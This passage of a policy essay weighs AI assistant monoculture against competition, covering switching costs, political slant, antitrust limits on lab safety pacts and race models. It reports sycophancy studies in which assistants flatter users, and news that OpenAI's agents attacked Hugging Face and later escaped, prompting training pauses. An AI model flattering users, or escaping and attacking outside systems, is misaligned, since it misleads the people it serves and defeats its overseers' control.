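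The worry about gaming carries over to public opinion more directly. If all assistants used one kind of model, someone planting false stories online would only need to learn how to get that kind to repeat them. Hedden and Raghavan reply that people can also game a varied system by concentrating on one firm. That is true, but a propagandist who gets one assistant out of ten to repeat a false story reaches only that assistant's users.

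The 2021 model relies on the wisdom of crowds, the idea that many independent judges usually know more between them than one judge does. Hedden and Raghavan raise three doubts about using this idea against monoculture. First, real judges make correlated errors, so variety helps less than the models assume. Second, firms that can gain from new information will look for it, which limits the damage from monoculture. In a generalisation of work by Kleinberg and others, the best possible outcome is at most twice as good as the one firms reach by choosing freely. Third, a single system can combine all the separate algorithms into an ensemble. In Hedden and Raghavan's simulations with 1,000 applicants, firms hired the best people when they used an ensemble that averaged all their estimates. They did nearly as well with separate algorithms, and worse with an ordinary shared algorithm.

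An ensemble could work well for facts. An assistant that asked five models for the date of a treaty and reported the majority answer would probably make fewer mistakes than any one of them. For political questions, an ensemble would be a poor substitute for variety, because whoever chose the models and the rule for combining them would control the only answer people saw. Averaging also assumes that the estimates centre on a true value, whereas averaging five views on abortion would just produce another view.

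Hedden and Raghavan find insufficient exploration perhaps the most compelling objection to monoculture. An algorithm that always recommends whatever looks best so far may drop a good option after unlucky early results and never correct the mistake. In their model, each person chooses between two options of unknown quality and picks the one with the better record. In the monoculture, everyone sees all the earlier results, while in the varied version, people are split into groups and each group sees only its own. They prove that, over a long enough period, the monoculture is more likely to end up wrong about which option is better.

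Hiring partly avoids this, because firms cannot all employ the same person and must try others. But Hedden and Raghavan say that the theorem gives a strong reason to prefer variety wherever anyone can choose any option regardless of what others do. People can choose ideas this way. If every assistant dismisses a new theory about the cause of a disease because the early evidence was weak, fewer people will look for better evidence. Their qualification also applies to ideas, since a small share of people who ignore the recommendation can keep the alternative under consideration, and many people still argue with ChatGPT.

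### What a rule would have to require

More separate owners would add little. At *r* = 0.6, going from five providers to ten raises the effective number of voices from 1.47 to 1.56. Keeping five and halving the correlation to 0.3 would raise it to 2.27. If each extra frontier model costs billions, lowering the correlation looks like much better value, provided a rule can do it.

Requiring different underlying models would help but would not be enough, because developers trained most of the similar models in these studies separately.

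Training on different data would do more to make providers independent. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, prove that when a shared dataset has a gap, training more models on it may not help, and the only general cure is more independent data. Suppose one document in 1,000 concerns a particular minority, and a developer collects 1,000 documents at random. (Real datasets are vastly larger, but the same arithmetic applies to rarer subjects.) The chance that none concerns the minority is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%. If ten companies train on that one collection, there is a 37% chance that all ten models have no data about the minority. If each company gathers its own 1,000 documents, the chance that all ten miss it is about one in 22,000. Pooling the ten collections would be just as likely to avoid the gap, and would give every model any documents about the minority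 that a single company had found. More data is therefore the remedy for this kind of gap, and a public archive of under-represented languages and regions, open to any developer, might help more than another company would.

Developers can also make models differ through tuning, which is far cheaper than training from scratch. DeepSeek's V3-0324 and V3.2 share a base model, yet their most common answers differed in 40 of the 96 categories in Parikh's census. V3.2 was also among the three least conventional models. But much of its variety was random. When Parikh asked for each model's single most likely answer, most of the gap between the two disappeared. Answering differently each time makes an assistant less monotonous but doesn't give it a distinct point of view.

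A ban on training with rivals' output would address another cause, but regulators would struggle to enforce it because so much of the web is already AI-written. For assistants that search, regulators could require a second supplier to use a different search index or license different publishers, and could check this from contracts.

The most direct rule would limit how similar providers' answers can be, but it would probably backfire. A provider could comply by adding random noise or by being wrong more often. In Kim and colleagues' hiring simulations, firms did best with the latest models, which were more alike than a random selection of models but also more accurate. The limit would have to apply only to questions on which informed people reasonably disagree, and a public body would have to list those questions. That would bring back the danger Kuenzler and Schmid saw in rules about balance,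 that a government could pressure whoever decides.

Publishing the similarity between each pair of assistants would avoid most of these problems. Kim and colleagues want leaderboards to track this similarity, and most leaderboards already have the necessary data. To avoid the problem Jo and colleagues identified, the publisher would have to fix the baseline and the set of models in advance, so that nobody could choose them to get a convenient result. A ministry looking for a second supplier could then pick an assistant that was nearly as accurate as the first but made different mistakes.

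## What people do when they are offered several assistants

Having assistants that make different mistakes does little for pluralism if nearly everyone uses the same one. People who have a choice might stay with the assistant they already use, which would leave influence concentrated despite the number of providers. They might use several, as pluralists hope. Or they might sort themselves by opinion, the left choosing one assistant and the right another. No provider would then dominate, but fewer people would hear anything they disagreed with.

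### Defaults and choice screens

A choice screen makes people pick a service from a list instead of starting them on a default. The EU made Google show one for search engines, with little effect on market shares. The best evidence on why comes from a field experiment by Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*. They recruited Americans who used Google or Bing on a computer and recorded their searches through a browser extension for two months. The final sample was 1,461 people. (Three of the researchers used to work at Microsoft, which owns Bing, and another has consulted for Google.)

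One group of Google users had to choose a default search engine, with step-by-step help to set it up, and only 1.2% chose Bing. Another group could earn $10 by using Bing for two weeks, and 58% switched. Those who switched then got the same free choice as the first group, and 33% of them kept Bing. People who accept money to try Bing may be less attached to Google to begin with, but those who kept Bing still made up about 19% of everyone who got the offer.

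What separated the groups was two weeks of using Bing. In an exit survey of people who had chosen to keep it, 66% said it was better than they had expected. In the researchers' model, the share of people who leave a default is

(1 − share who never reconsider) × (share of the others who think the rival is better).

A choice screen makes everyone reconsider, but it doesn't change their opinion of a rival they have never used. Many people were also close to indifferent, so a slightly better opinion of Bing was enough to make them switch.

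A third group got $10 to use Bing for just two days, with no reminder afterwards to choose again. Two months later, 46% of those who accepted were still using Bing. When these users were asked why, 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or couldn't be bothered, and 38% said they preferred it. Inertia therefore helps whichever company's product is the default. The researchers estimate that 34% of users never reconsider.

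They used these results to simulate policies for American desktop search, starting from an 11% share for Bing.

| Simulated policy | Change in Bing's share, in points | Change in benefit to each user per year |
|---|---|---|
| Choice screen when people install Chrome | +1.3 | Small gain |
| Bing as the default on every browser | +39 | −$73 |
| Bing as the default, with a choice screen later | +15 | About zero |
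| No inattention, switching costs or misjudged quality | +13 | +$6 |

Making Bing the default everywhere would disperse users most, but many would be left using a search engine they strongly disliked. The delayed choice screen avoids this by letting people try Bing before they decide.

Scott Morton (2026), in *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe*, calls Google's choice screens for search in the EU unhelpful, so better ones might help more. But poor design can't fully explain why people stay with Google, because the experiment's participants had clear instructions and still stayed.

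### Trying two assistants and relying on two

Lack of experience with rivals is a smaller obstacle for assistants than for search engines. For *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, Zou (2026) surveyed 1,999 American users in June 2026. In the previous month, 86% had used ChatGPT and 77% had used Gemini, yet ChatGPT was the main assistant for 58% and Gemini for only 25%. Most people who prefer ChatGPT have evidently tried its largest rival, so trying it again would probably teach them less than Google users learned from trying Bing.

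A smaller assistant may have more to gain from being tried. Among people who had heard of Claude but didn't use it, 41% ranked it among the three assistants they trusted most, compared with 76% of its users. That 35-point gap was the largest for any assistant, and ChatGPT's was 24 points. Zou's survey can't rule out that part of the gap arises because people who already trust Claude are more likely to try it.

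Multi-homing means using several competing services side by side. Four in five of Zou's respondents had tried a second assistant, but only about 43% deliberately used different assistants for different tasks, meaning that they named different main assistants for at least two of six kinds of task. This figure is a poor measure of how many people get a second opinion. It would include a programmer who writes code with Claude and asks ChatGPT about everything else, even though that person gets only ChatGPT's answers on politics. This pattern may be common, since Claude is the main assistant for 33% of coding but only 7% of users overall. The figure also leaves out people who check one assistant's answers with another but always name the same one as their main assistant.

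Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, report that 82% of 170 active users had used at least two assistants in the past six months, and 53% at least three. The respondents were enthusiasts, recruited mainly through technology forums and professional networks. Awan and colleagues infer that switching costs are negligible, but their figures show only that adding an assistant is easy, and giving up the first one may be harder.

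### Memory and personal data

Allcott and colleagues estimate that switching between search engines takes negligible effort once people think about the choice. But an assistant with memory may, after a year, have stored someone's job, their children's ages, how they like their emails written and what they decided about the mortgage. A rival starts with none of this, so its first answers may be worse even if its model is better. Zou expects this stored context to make switching harder, but did not measure by how much.

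People who use several assistants face a milder version of the problem. *One Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of people who combine AI models in everyday life, notes that they have to manage diverging conversation histories. Someone who plans a holiday with ChatGPT and then asks Claude about flights has to explain the holiday again, so the easiest solution is to go back to ChatGPT.

Data on the phone can also keep people using the default assistant. Scott Morton explains that Android keeps a central store of data from a user's apps, which only the default assistant can search. If Gemini is the default, a rival can't look up a flight in the user's email or check their calendar. The EU's order on Android should open this data to rivals that have a certificate. Scott Morton also thinks that letting several assistants listen for their own wake words would encourage multi-homing, because users could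 call on any of them without changing settings.

### Will rival assistants slant towards different audiences?

If inertia weakened, people might choose assistants that shared their politics. Sendhil Mullainathan and Andrei Shleifer showed how competition can encourage this in *The Market for News* (2005). Their readers want accurate news but also like to have their beliefs confirmed. Suppose that the evidence on some question is *d*, a reader believes *b*, and a newspaper adds a slant *s*, so that it reports *d* + *s*. The slant costs the reader χ*s*² in lost accuracy, and disagreement with the report costs φ(*d* + *s* − *b*)². The slant that makes the total cost smallest is

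*s* = φ(*b* − *d*) / (χ + φ).

The newspaper pleases this reader most when it shifts its report partway from the evidence toward the reader's belief. If χ and φ are equal, it shifts the report halfway.

As an invented example, suppose that a tax cut had no effect on jobs (*d* = 0) and that readers' beliefs about its effect range evenly from −2 to +2. A single newspaper that sells to everyone aims at the average belief, which happens to be 0, so it reports the truth. Two newspapers earn more by slanting their reports in opposite directions, because similar papers have to compete on price. In the model, each aims at a belief one and a half times as extreme as that of its most extreme readers, which here means −3 and +3. The papers then report −1.5 and +1.5, halfway between the truth and their targets. Both are less accurate than the single newspaper, although anyone who reads both can average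 them and recover the truth.

The single newspaper is accurate only because its readers are right on average. If their average belief were +1, the paper would report +0.5, and no rival would contradict it.

In *Media Bias and Reputation* (2006), Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro are more hopeful about competition. The readers in their model want only the truth but don't know which outlets are reliable. Suppose a reader is 80% sure that a claim is true and thinks an outlet is equally likely to be good (always right) or bad (guessing at random). The reader's confidence that the outlet is good rises from 50% to 62% if it confirms the claim and falls to 29% if it denies it. Even an honest outlet therefore has a reason to tell readers what they expect.

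That changes if readers later learn the truth. If the claim turns out to be false, an outlet that denied it rises to 67% and one that confirmed it falls to zero. Competition can improve accuracy because rivals may supply the evidence that exposes a false report.

For assistants, this should work best on questions users can check, such as when a train leaves, and less well on subtle political slant, which they may never notice.

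So far, assistants don't seem to have moved apart politically as the newspapers do in the 2005 model. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) tested six chatbots on the parties and issues in Sweden's 2026 election. All but Grok tended towards the position of the largest party, the Social Democrats. Grok's answers were tied between the Social Democrats and the centre-right Moderates. The chatbots generally followed instructions to take a positive or negative line, so providers could give them different slants if they saw a market for it.

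Assistants also differ from newspapers in that one provider can give each user a different answer. By the formula above, a provider that knew every user's beliefs would tell someone at +2 that the tax cut's effect was +1, and someone at −2 that it was −1. Users would get answers slanted towards their own side without switching providers.

Some evidence suggests that assistants already adjust in this way. In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025), researchers gave ChatGPT politically revealing statements through its memory and custom instructions, then asked it eight questions on other topics. Its answers shifted towards the politics it had inferred. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) tested six assistants from different companies using scripted users who were identical except for a randomly assigned political identity. The assistants differed in how they responded.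 Claude, for instance, refused to engage with most users on contentious topics, and engaged more with conservatives but did not move towards their views.

Much less is known about whether people choose assistants for their politics. People can at least notice a leaning. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026), liberals and conservatives used chatbots designed to lean left or right. They felt politically closer to chatbots that shared their side, though the two groups' ratings overlapped a good deal. The Reuters Institute found that 16% of people on the far left and 15% on the far right use chatbots for news each week, compared with 10% overall. It attributes this to their greater interest in news, and does not say which assistants they use.

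Sorting is most likely among Grok users, since those in Awan and colleagues' survey were drawn to its content policy. But Grok was the main assistant for only 1.8% of the people Zou surveyed, which is a very small group even if all of them chose it for its politics.

### Does competition reward flattery?

A provider can also please people with different politics by agreeing with each of them. Researchers call this tendency to flatter users and agree too readily sycophancy, and it comes partly from training. Developers often train models on people's ratings of the models' answers, and *Position* (2026), a paper arguing for models that serve users' well-being, explains that raters who reward affirmation teach a model to endorse what users believe. Critics of dispersal could add that competition makes this worse, because a provider that contradicts its users will lose them to one that doesn't.

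*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for this charge. In one of its three experiments, 800 people discussed a real quarrel from their own lives with an AI model. Some got a model that endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models do, and others got one made less agreeable. People who talked to the agreeable model rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to make amends. They also trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. An earlier preprint covering two of the experiments (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that people rated the agreeable answers about 9% higher in quality.

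Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) got a different result in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* when they increased the flattery. Their 1,500 participants each made ten decisions out of a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then talked to an ordinary chatbot for some decisions and to one instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning for others. The ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported the participant's leaning. The instruction increased that gap to 59 points.

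Participants rated the more flattering chatbot 0.07 points less useful on a five-point scale and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again, though the second difference could be due to chance. A better model mattered more, as participants were 5.6 percentage points more likely to want GPT-5.2 again than the older GPT-4o.

These results are compatible. Cheng and colleagues compared ordinary flattery with much less of it, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared it with much more. People may like about as much flattery as they get now. (The topics also differed, and people may want more support over a quarrel than over an investment.) If they do like the current amount, competition would do little to increase flattery, but a provider that cut it sharply could lose users. Conlon and Schwardmann also tested 54 other models from eight companies and found no significant increase in sycophancy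 since 2024, a period of intense competition.

Neither experiment compared a market with one provider to a market with several. A monopolist could reduce flattery without losing users to a rival, but it might not want to if flattery increases use of its assistant. Competition does let people who dislike flattery switch providers. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), many users saw ChatGPT's agreeableness as a deliberate business decision. Some tried to reduce it through customisation but felt this made the model less intelligent. A provider with a more candid assistant could attract these users.

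Flattering advice may also do less harm than expected. In a study by Conlon and Schwardmann, an ordinary chatbot brought the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together by 0.22 standard deviations, probably because it still mentioned things they had overlooked. A more flattering chatbot had no clear effect either way. Of 249 researchers surveyed beforehand for the study, 82% predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would push people further in the direction they were already leaning. Conlon and Schwardmann warn that the results may differ for questions tied to people's identity, which include much of politics.

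### What a divided public can still correct

Pluralists can reply that a public whose members use different assistants is still harder to mislead than one that relies on a single assistant. If one provider's assistant gives a false figure for a hospital's death rate, people who use another may see a different figure and ask why.

Only a few people need to compare assistants' answers for an error to be exposed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20,000 people put the same question to two assistants, and each has a one in 10,000 chance of noticing a false figure and publicising it. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%. With only one assistant, nobody could catch the error by comparing answers, though they might still learn of it from a newspaper.

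The reply works only if the assistants disagree, which is doubtful for errors that come from shared training data. A correction also has to reach the people who were misled, and they have to believe it. If the public has sorted itself into sides, they may dismiss it as coming from the other side. Dispersal still makes it more likely that someone will publish a correction, which journalists and officials can then check.

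Portable data would make it easier for people to switch assistants. Suppose a rival would be worth $2 a month more to someone who expects to use it for a year, a gain of $24. They would stay with their current assistant if teaching the rival what it has stored about them took effort they value at $30, but would switch if a file transfer cut that to $5. EU data protection law already lets people take personal data they have provided to one company and give it to another. That should cover what a user typed, but probably not the conclusions an assistant has drawn about them, which may be the most useful part of its memory.

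Transferring an assistant's memory to another assistant could also carry over the first one's slant. If the memory reveals the user's politics, the new assistant may adjust its answers in the same direction. People should therefore be able to remove political details before a transfer and to ask questions with memory turned off.

*How we'll fight the platform war against Big AI* (Dash, 2026) goes further and proposes that people reach AI through open tools that no big provider controls and that can switch between providers at any moment. Such a tool could store the user's history, so changing models would take almost no effort. Dash concedes that using free models this way is still too clunky for most people. The tool would also need to show which model was answering, because otherwise users couldn't compare the models.

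People could compare assistants most easily if they saw two answers to the same question side by side. If the providers' names were hidden, users couldn't choose by brand or reputation, though they could still prefer the answer that agreed with them. To find out how much this matters, a regulator could adapt the search experiment by paying a random sample of users to try a second assistant for two weeks. For half of them, it would transfer the saved memory from their first assistant. It could then see which assistant users kept and whether they had chosen the one closer to their own politics.

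## Whether rival providers can still cooperate on safety

Adding developers could make AI more dangerous even if it gave the public better choices. A developer with close rivals may feel unable to slow down when its tests reveal something alarming, because customers will switch to rivals that don't. The developers could agree to slow down together, but antitrust regulators and courts are very suspicious of such agreements.

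### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of this problem. Several teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a fixed capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down, and a less capable team can win by taking fewer of them.

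The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't mind who succeeds, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, even its own, so all *n* teams choose the same *s*. If one of them lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than losing, so it gains ε*se*/μ. But it had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely by ε, which costs it ε/*n*. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost, which happens at

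*s* = μ / (*en*),

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. The chance of disaster is 1 − *s*.

Having more teams raises the risk of an AI disaster because each team is less likely to win, and so has less to lose by making its own AI unsafe. Enmity between teams raises it because losing is then worse. The risk is lower when ability largely decides the race (a high μ), because skimping on safety then gives a team little advantage.

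Armstrong and colleagues also work out what happens when teams know their own capability, or everyone's. With μ = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What teams know | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Five teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

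Competition is safest when the teams don't know how capable any of them is. When they do know, the strongest team always wins, but a rival close behind forces it to cut safety to stay ahead. AI labs can compare their models on public rankings, so they are probably closer to the second case.

Adding teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. At *e* = 0.5 and μ = 5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five.

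The model is a weaker argument against dispersal than it first seems. In the simplest case, with *e* and μ both at 1, the risk is zero with one team, 50% with two, 80% with five and 90% with ten. Most of the risk comes from having any rival at all, so someone who already accepts five frontier developers has accepted most of it. The model also covers only teams racing to build the most powerful AI, so ten assistants that rent the same AI model don't increase the number of teams.

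### What the result depends on

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the race has one winner and that only the winner's precautions matter. If the second-best lab can still run a good business, then *e*, which measures how bad it is for a lab when a rival wins, is lower.

These race models also assume that a disaster hurts every team equally, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out. *To regulate or not* (2019) instead models a race in which the risk falls on the developer that ignores safety. A developer that expects to bear the harm from its own accidents has a much stronger reason to avoid them.

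The size of the disaster matters too, because *e* measures how bad losing is compared with catastrophe. In this model, labs that fear disaster enough don't cut corners. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lab values winning at 100, a rival's safe success at 60 and a disaster at −900. The gap between winning and losing to a safe rival is 40 out of a range of 1,000, so *e* is 0.04. With five teams and μ = 1, the formula gives *s* = 5, which is above the maximum, so every team chooses complete safety.

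*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion. In its model, rivals lose so much by coming second that they deploy early, however large the shared catastrophe would be. If a lab expects its rivals to take the risk anyway, it would give up the chance to be first by waiting, without preventing the catastrophe. So fear of catastrophe restrains a lab only if it thinks its own restraint will change what happens, and a binding agreement with its rivals could give it that confidence.

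Armstrong and colleagues leave such agreements out of the calculation, though they suggest that friendlier teams could make them.

### What developers did in 2026

Some of what AI companies said in 2026 fits the model. In an essay that Felstead (2026) discusses in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. It warned that pausing alone "would change who the front-runner is." In July, senior employees of several leading labs signed a statement that acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They asked the US government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development.

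OpenAI, however, did slow down on its own. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, it paused reinforcement learning (a stage of training that rewards a model for good results) and work on its next model, Astra, and slowed its wider development, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. Fortune reported that OpenAI paused training a second time in late September, after its agents escaped again.

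These pauses are evidence against the bleakest version of the race, in which no developer ever stops first. They fit the 2019 model better, because everyone knew whose agents had attacked Hugging Face, and OpenAI's reputation suffered. But OpenAI stopped after accidents, so the pauses are weaker evidence that a lab would stop because of a worrying test result that no outsider had seen. A company that pauses by itself can also start again whenever it likes.

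On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier." The first step he proposed was for each company to give independent evaluators lasting, employee-like access to its internal systems, which a company can do without its rivals. Amodei also wanted companies to cooperate on slowing down, and asked the government for a "narrow waiver" from antitrust law for some safety conversations. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with him that day.

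Three days later OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and needed no waiver, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* reports that the talks appeared to concern safety measures rather than a broad agreement to slow or halt development, and that difference is very important in law.

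### Sharing, testing and pausing

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements "in restraint of trade." Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, which weighs the benefits to competition against the harms. They condemn a few kinds outright, or *per se*, without considering the companies' reasons. These include agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output.

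Nicholas Felstead, an AI policy fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, sorts safety cooperation by how close it comes to forbidden kinds of cooperation, most fully in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025). The paper includes four kinds of pause drawn from a 2023 proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under that proposal, developers would stop work on a model that failed tests for dangerous capabilities, and rivals would stop work on similar models.

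| Cooperation | Antitrust risk, on Felstead's analysis |
|---|---|
| Sharing safety methods and reports of accidents | Usually low, but higher if companies reveal prices, release dates or product plans |
| Testing each other's models | Usually low, but less certain for unreleased models |
| Each lab decides for itself to pause | Little, because there is no agreement |
| Labs sign a contract to pause | High, because a court may condemn it as a limit on output |
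| Each lab signs with a shared auditor, who tells all of them when to pause | Uncertain, but easier to defend than a direct contract |
| The law requires a pause | None for companies that obey it |

In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that fear of regulators may have kept them from testing unreleased models. Testing before release would be more useful because the developer could still fix the problems its rival found, but the rival might also learn what the developer planned to release and when.

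A pause is the hardest case because the terms that make it work also make it look illegal. Developers will trust a pause only if everyone commits to it, reports failed tests, submits to checks and faces consequences for cheating. A plaintiff could use each of those terms to prove that competitors had agreed to limit output.

The companies also can't count on a court to accept safety as a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, engineers argued that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this argument as an attack on the Sherman Act itself, which is based on the assumption that competition is good. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI developers, because a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who had bought nothing from them. But even a company likely to win might prefer to avoid years of litigation,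 the risk of triple damages and suits by state attorneys general.

OpenAI's charter contains an odd example of the problem. In it, OpenAI promises to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first, and to start assisting it. OpenAI could decide on its own to stop competing, but it would presumably need the rival's consent to assist it, and the two would then have an agreement that limited output.

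Dispersal makes cooperation on safety more cumbersome. Each pair of developers might want a lawyer's approval before sharing an unreleased model, and five developers form ten pairs while ten form 45. A pause that requires every developer to join is also harder to arrange. If each had an independent 90% chance of joining, all five would join 59% of the time and all ten would join 35% of the time.

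### The subscribers' lawsuit

Six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google in a federal court in California. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, mostly through the public statements of 12 September, and that subscribers will get less for their money.

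In their complaint, quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, the plaintiffs argue that the law doesn't let competitors "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous." They don't object to a company slowing down by itself or, Fortune reports, to the companies asking the government for regulation.

The suit looks weak on the question of agreement. Several executives praised an essay on the same day, but courts have held that rivals do not break Section 1 by behaving alike unless they agreed to do so. The plaintiffs will need evidence that the companies promised each other something. Still, the case shows that Felstead's concern about private lawsuits was realistic, and it may make company lawyers more cautious about what executives say to each other.

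### Sharing defences against copying

Developers also disagree with officials over how far they may cooperate to stop others from copying their models. One way to copy a model is distillation, which means training a new model on the existing one's answers. In 2026 Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed signs that Chinese labs were using deception to do this on an industrial scale. The copies are often released as open-weight models, without reliable safeguards.

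Each company sees only part of such a campaign, and they could spot more of it by pooling suspicious account details, network addresses and patterns of use. According to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, Chris Meserole, who runs an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, testified that its members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation and, because of antitrust concerns, had not discussed how to counter it at all. He also said that distillation had helped cut the American lead from 12–18 months to 4–6 months.

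Other experts think the companies are too timid. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, says that genuine cooperation on safety and security needs no exemption "because the antitrust laws don't prohibit that kind of work," according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. The Just Security article concedes that current law presumably allows some sharing of security information. The article isn't neutral, as it was written by people at the Law Reform Institute, which advised the sponsors of a bill to protect such cooperation.

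The article makes a stronger case about releases. A company might at first give a powerful new model only to trusted customers, to delay copying. This achieves little if a rival sells a comparable model to everyone the same week. The companies would have to restrict their releases together, which is much closer to limiting output than sharing lists of suspicious accounts.

Stopping distillation would slow the spread of dangerous capabilities, and might make models less alike, since fewer would learn from each other's answers. But distillation is a cheap way for a newcomer to catch up. If the three biggest labs jointly blocked it, the public could end up with fewer independent models.

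### How a safety agreement can shelter a cartel

Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said in September that he would be "deeply suspicious" of requests for an antitrust exemption. "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," he told an audience in Washington, meaning that the big labs wanted protection from challengers. Some lawmakers and smaller technology companies share this worry, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*.

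The labs might want a slowdown even if AI were perfectly safe. Suppose four of them each spend $10 billion a year on improving their models, mainly to keep up with each other. If all four cut this to $6 billion, none falls behind the others and together they save $16 billion a year. Subscribers pay the same price for a product that improves more slowly. A sincere safety pause would produce the same savings, so outsiders could not use the companies' accounts to tell which kind of slowdown it was.

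Safety standards can exclude rivals too. *The "Safety" Cartel*, a blog post by aicentral, observes that a company that helps set a safety threshold gains influence over when a competitor's model can go on sale. Cooperation is already selective. The Frontier Model Forum's members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, with no start-ups. The state newspaper China Daily similarly criticized Amodei's plan as a "club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced," according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*.

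This is a good objection to a broad exemption, but a narrow exemption could address much of it. An agreement to pause is less suspicious if a published test triggers it, an outsider runs the test, the pause ends on a fixed date unless renewed, and any developer can join on the same terms. The exemption should also cover only agreements about dangerous capabilities, because labs that agreed on how their assistants should discuss immigration, for example, would give up the independence that dispersal is meant to protect.

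### Guidance, a safe harbour or an order

Guidance from the antitrust agencies would be the quickest remedy. The Justice Department and the FTC had guidelines on cooperation between competitors from 2000 until December 2024, when they withdrew them. Under the guidelines, the agencies normally did not challenge a research collaboration if at least three other independent research efforts could substitute for it. Two of five frontier labs could therefore have worked together, because three would remain, but an agreement among all five would not have qualified. Having more developers would make it easier for a few of them to cooperate under such a rule, but a pause would still need nearly all of them to take part.

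The agencies asked for comments on new guidelines in early 2026. By October the Justice Department was reportedly considering updated guidance, and the head of its antitrust division, Stanley Woodward, had offered a meeting to any frontier lab with a concern. He pointed to a 2014 statement that reassured companies about sharing information on cyber threats. That statement covers technical warnings and defences, so it would not settle whether labs may coordinate release dates. Guidance also can't stop private plaintiffs or states from suing, as Congress recognised when it passed a 2015 law to protect the sharing of cyber threat information.

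A legal safe harbour would go further. On 23 July Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks and two members of the House introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act. It would protect companies that share information, help each other or coordinate delays to deal with any of six listed risks, including distillation by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, help with weapons of mass destruction, and people losing the ability to oversee an AI or switch it off.

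The bill has real safeguards. A company would have to prove that it acted in good faith and exclusively to address a listed risk. It would have to notify the Justice Department before joining a coordinated delay, and the department could ask a court to stop conduct likely to make the risk worse. The word "exclusively" may be too strict, though, because a lab that pauses also saves money, and a plaintiff will point that out.

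The bill's prospects depend partly on the annual defence bill. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported the attempt in September, while Bloomberg's source said the exemption had already been added. According to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*, the Senate failed in July to start debating its version of the defence bill, in a procedural vote of 50 to 46, and in late November lawmakers still hoped to pass a final bill by the end of the year.

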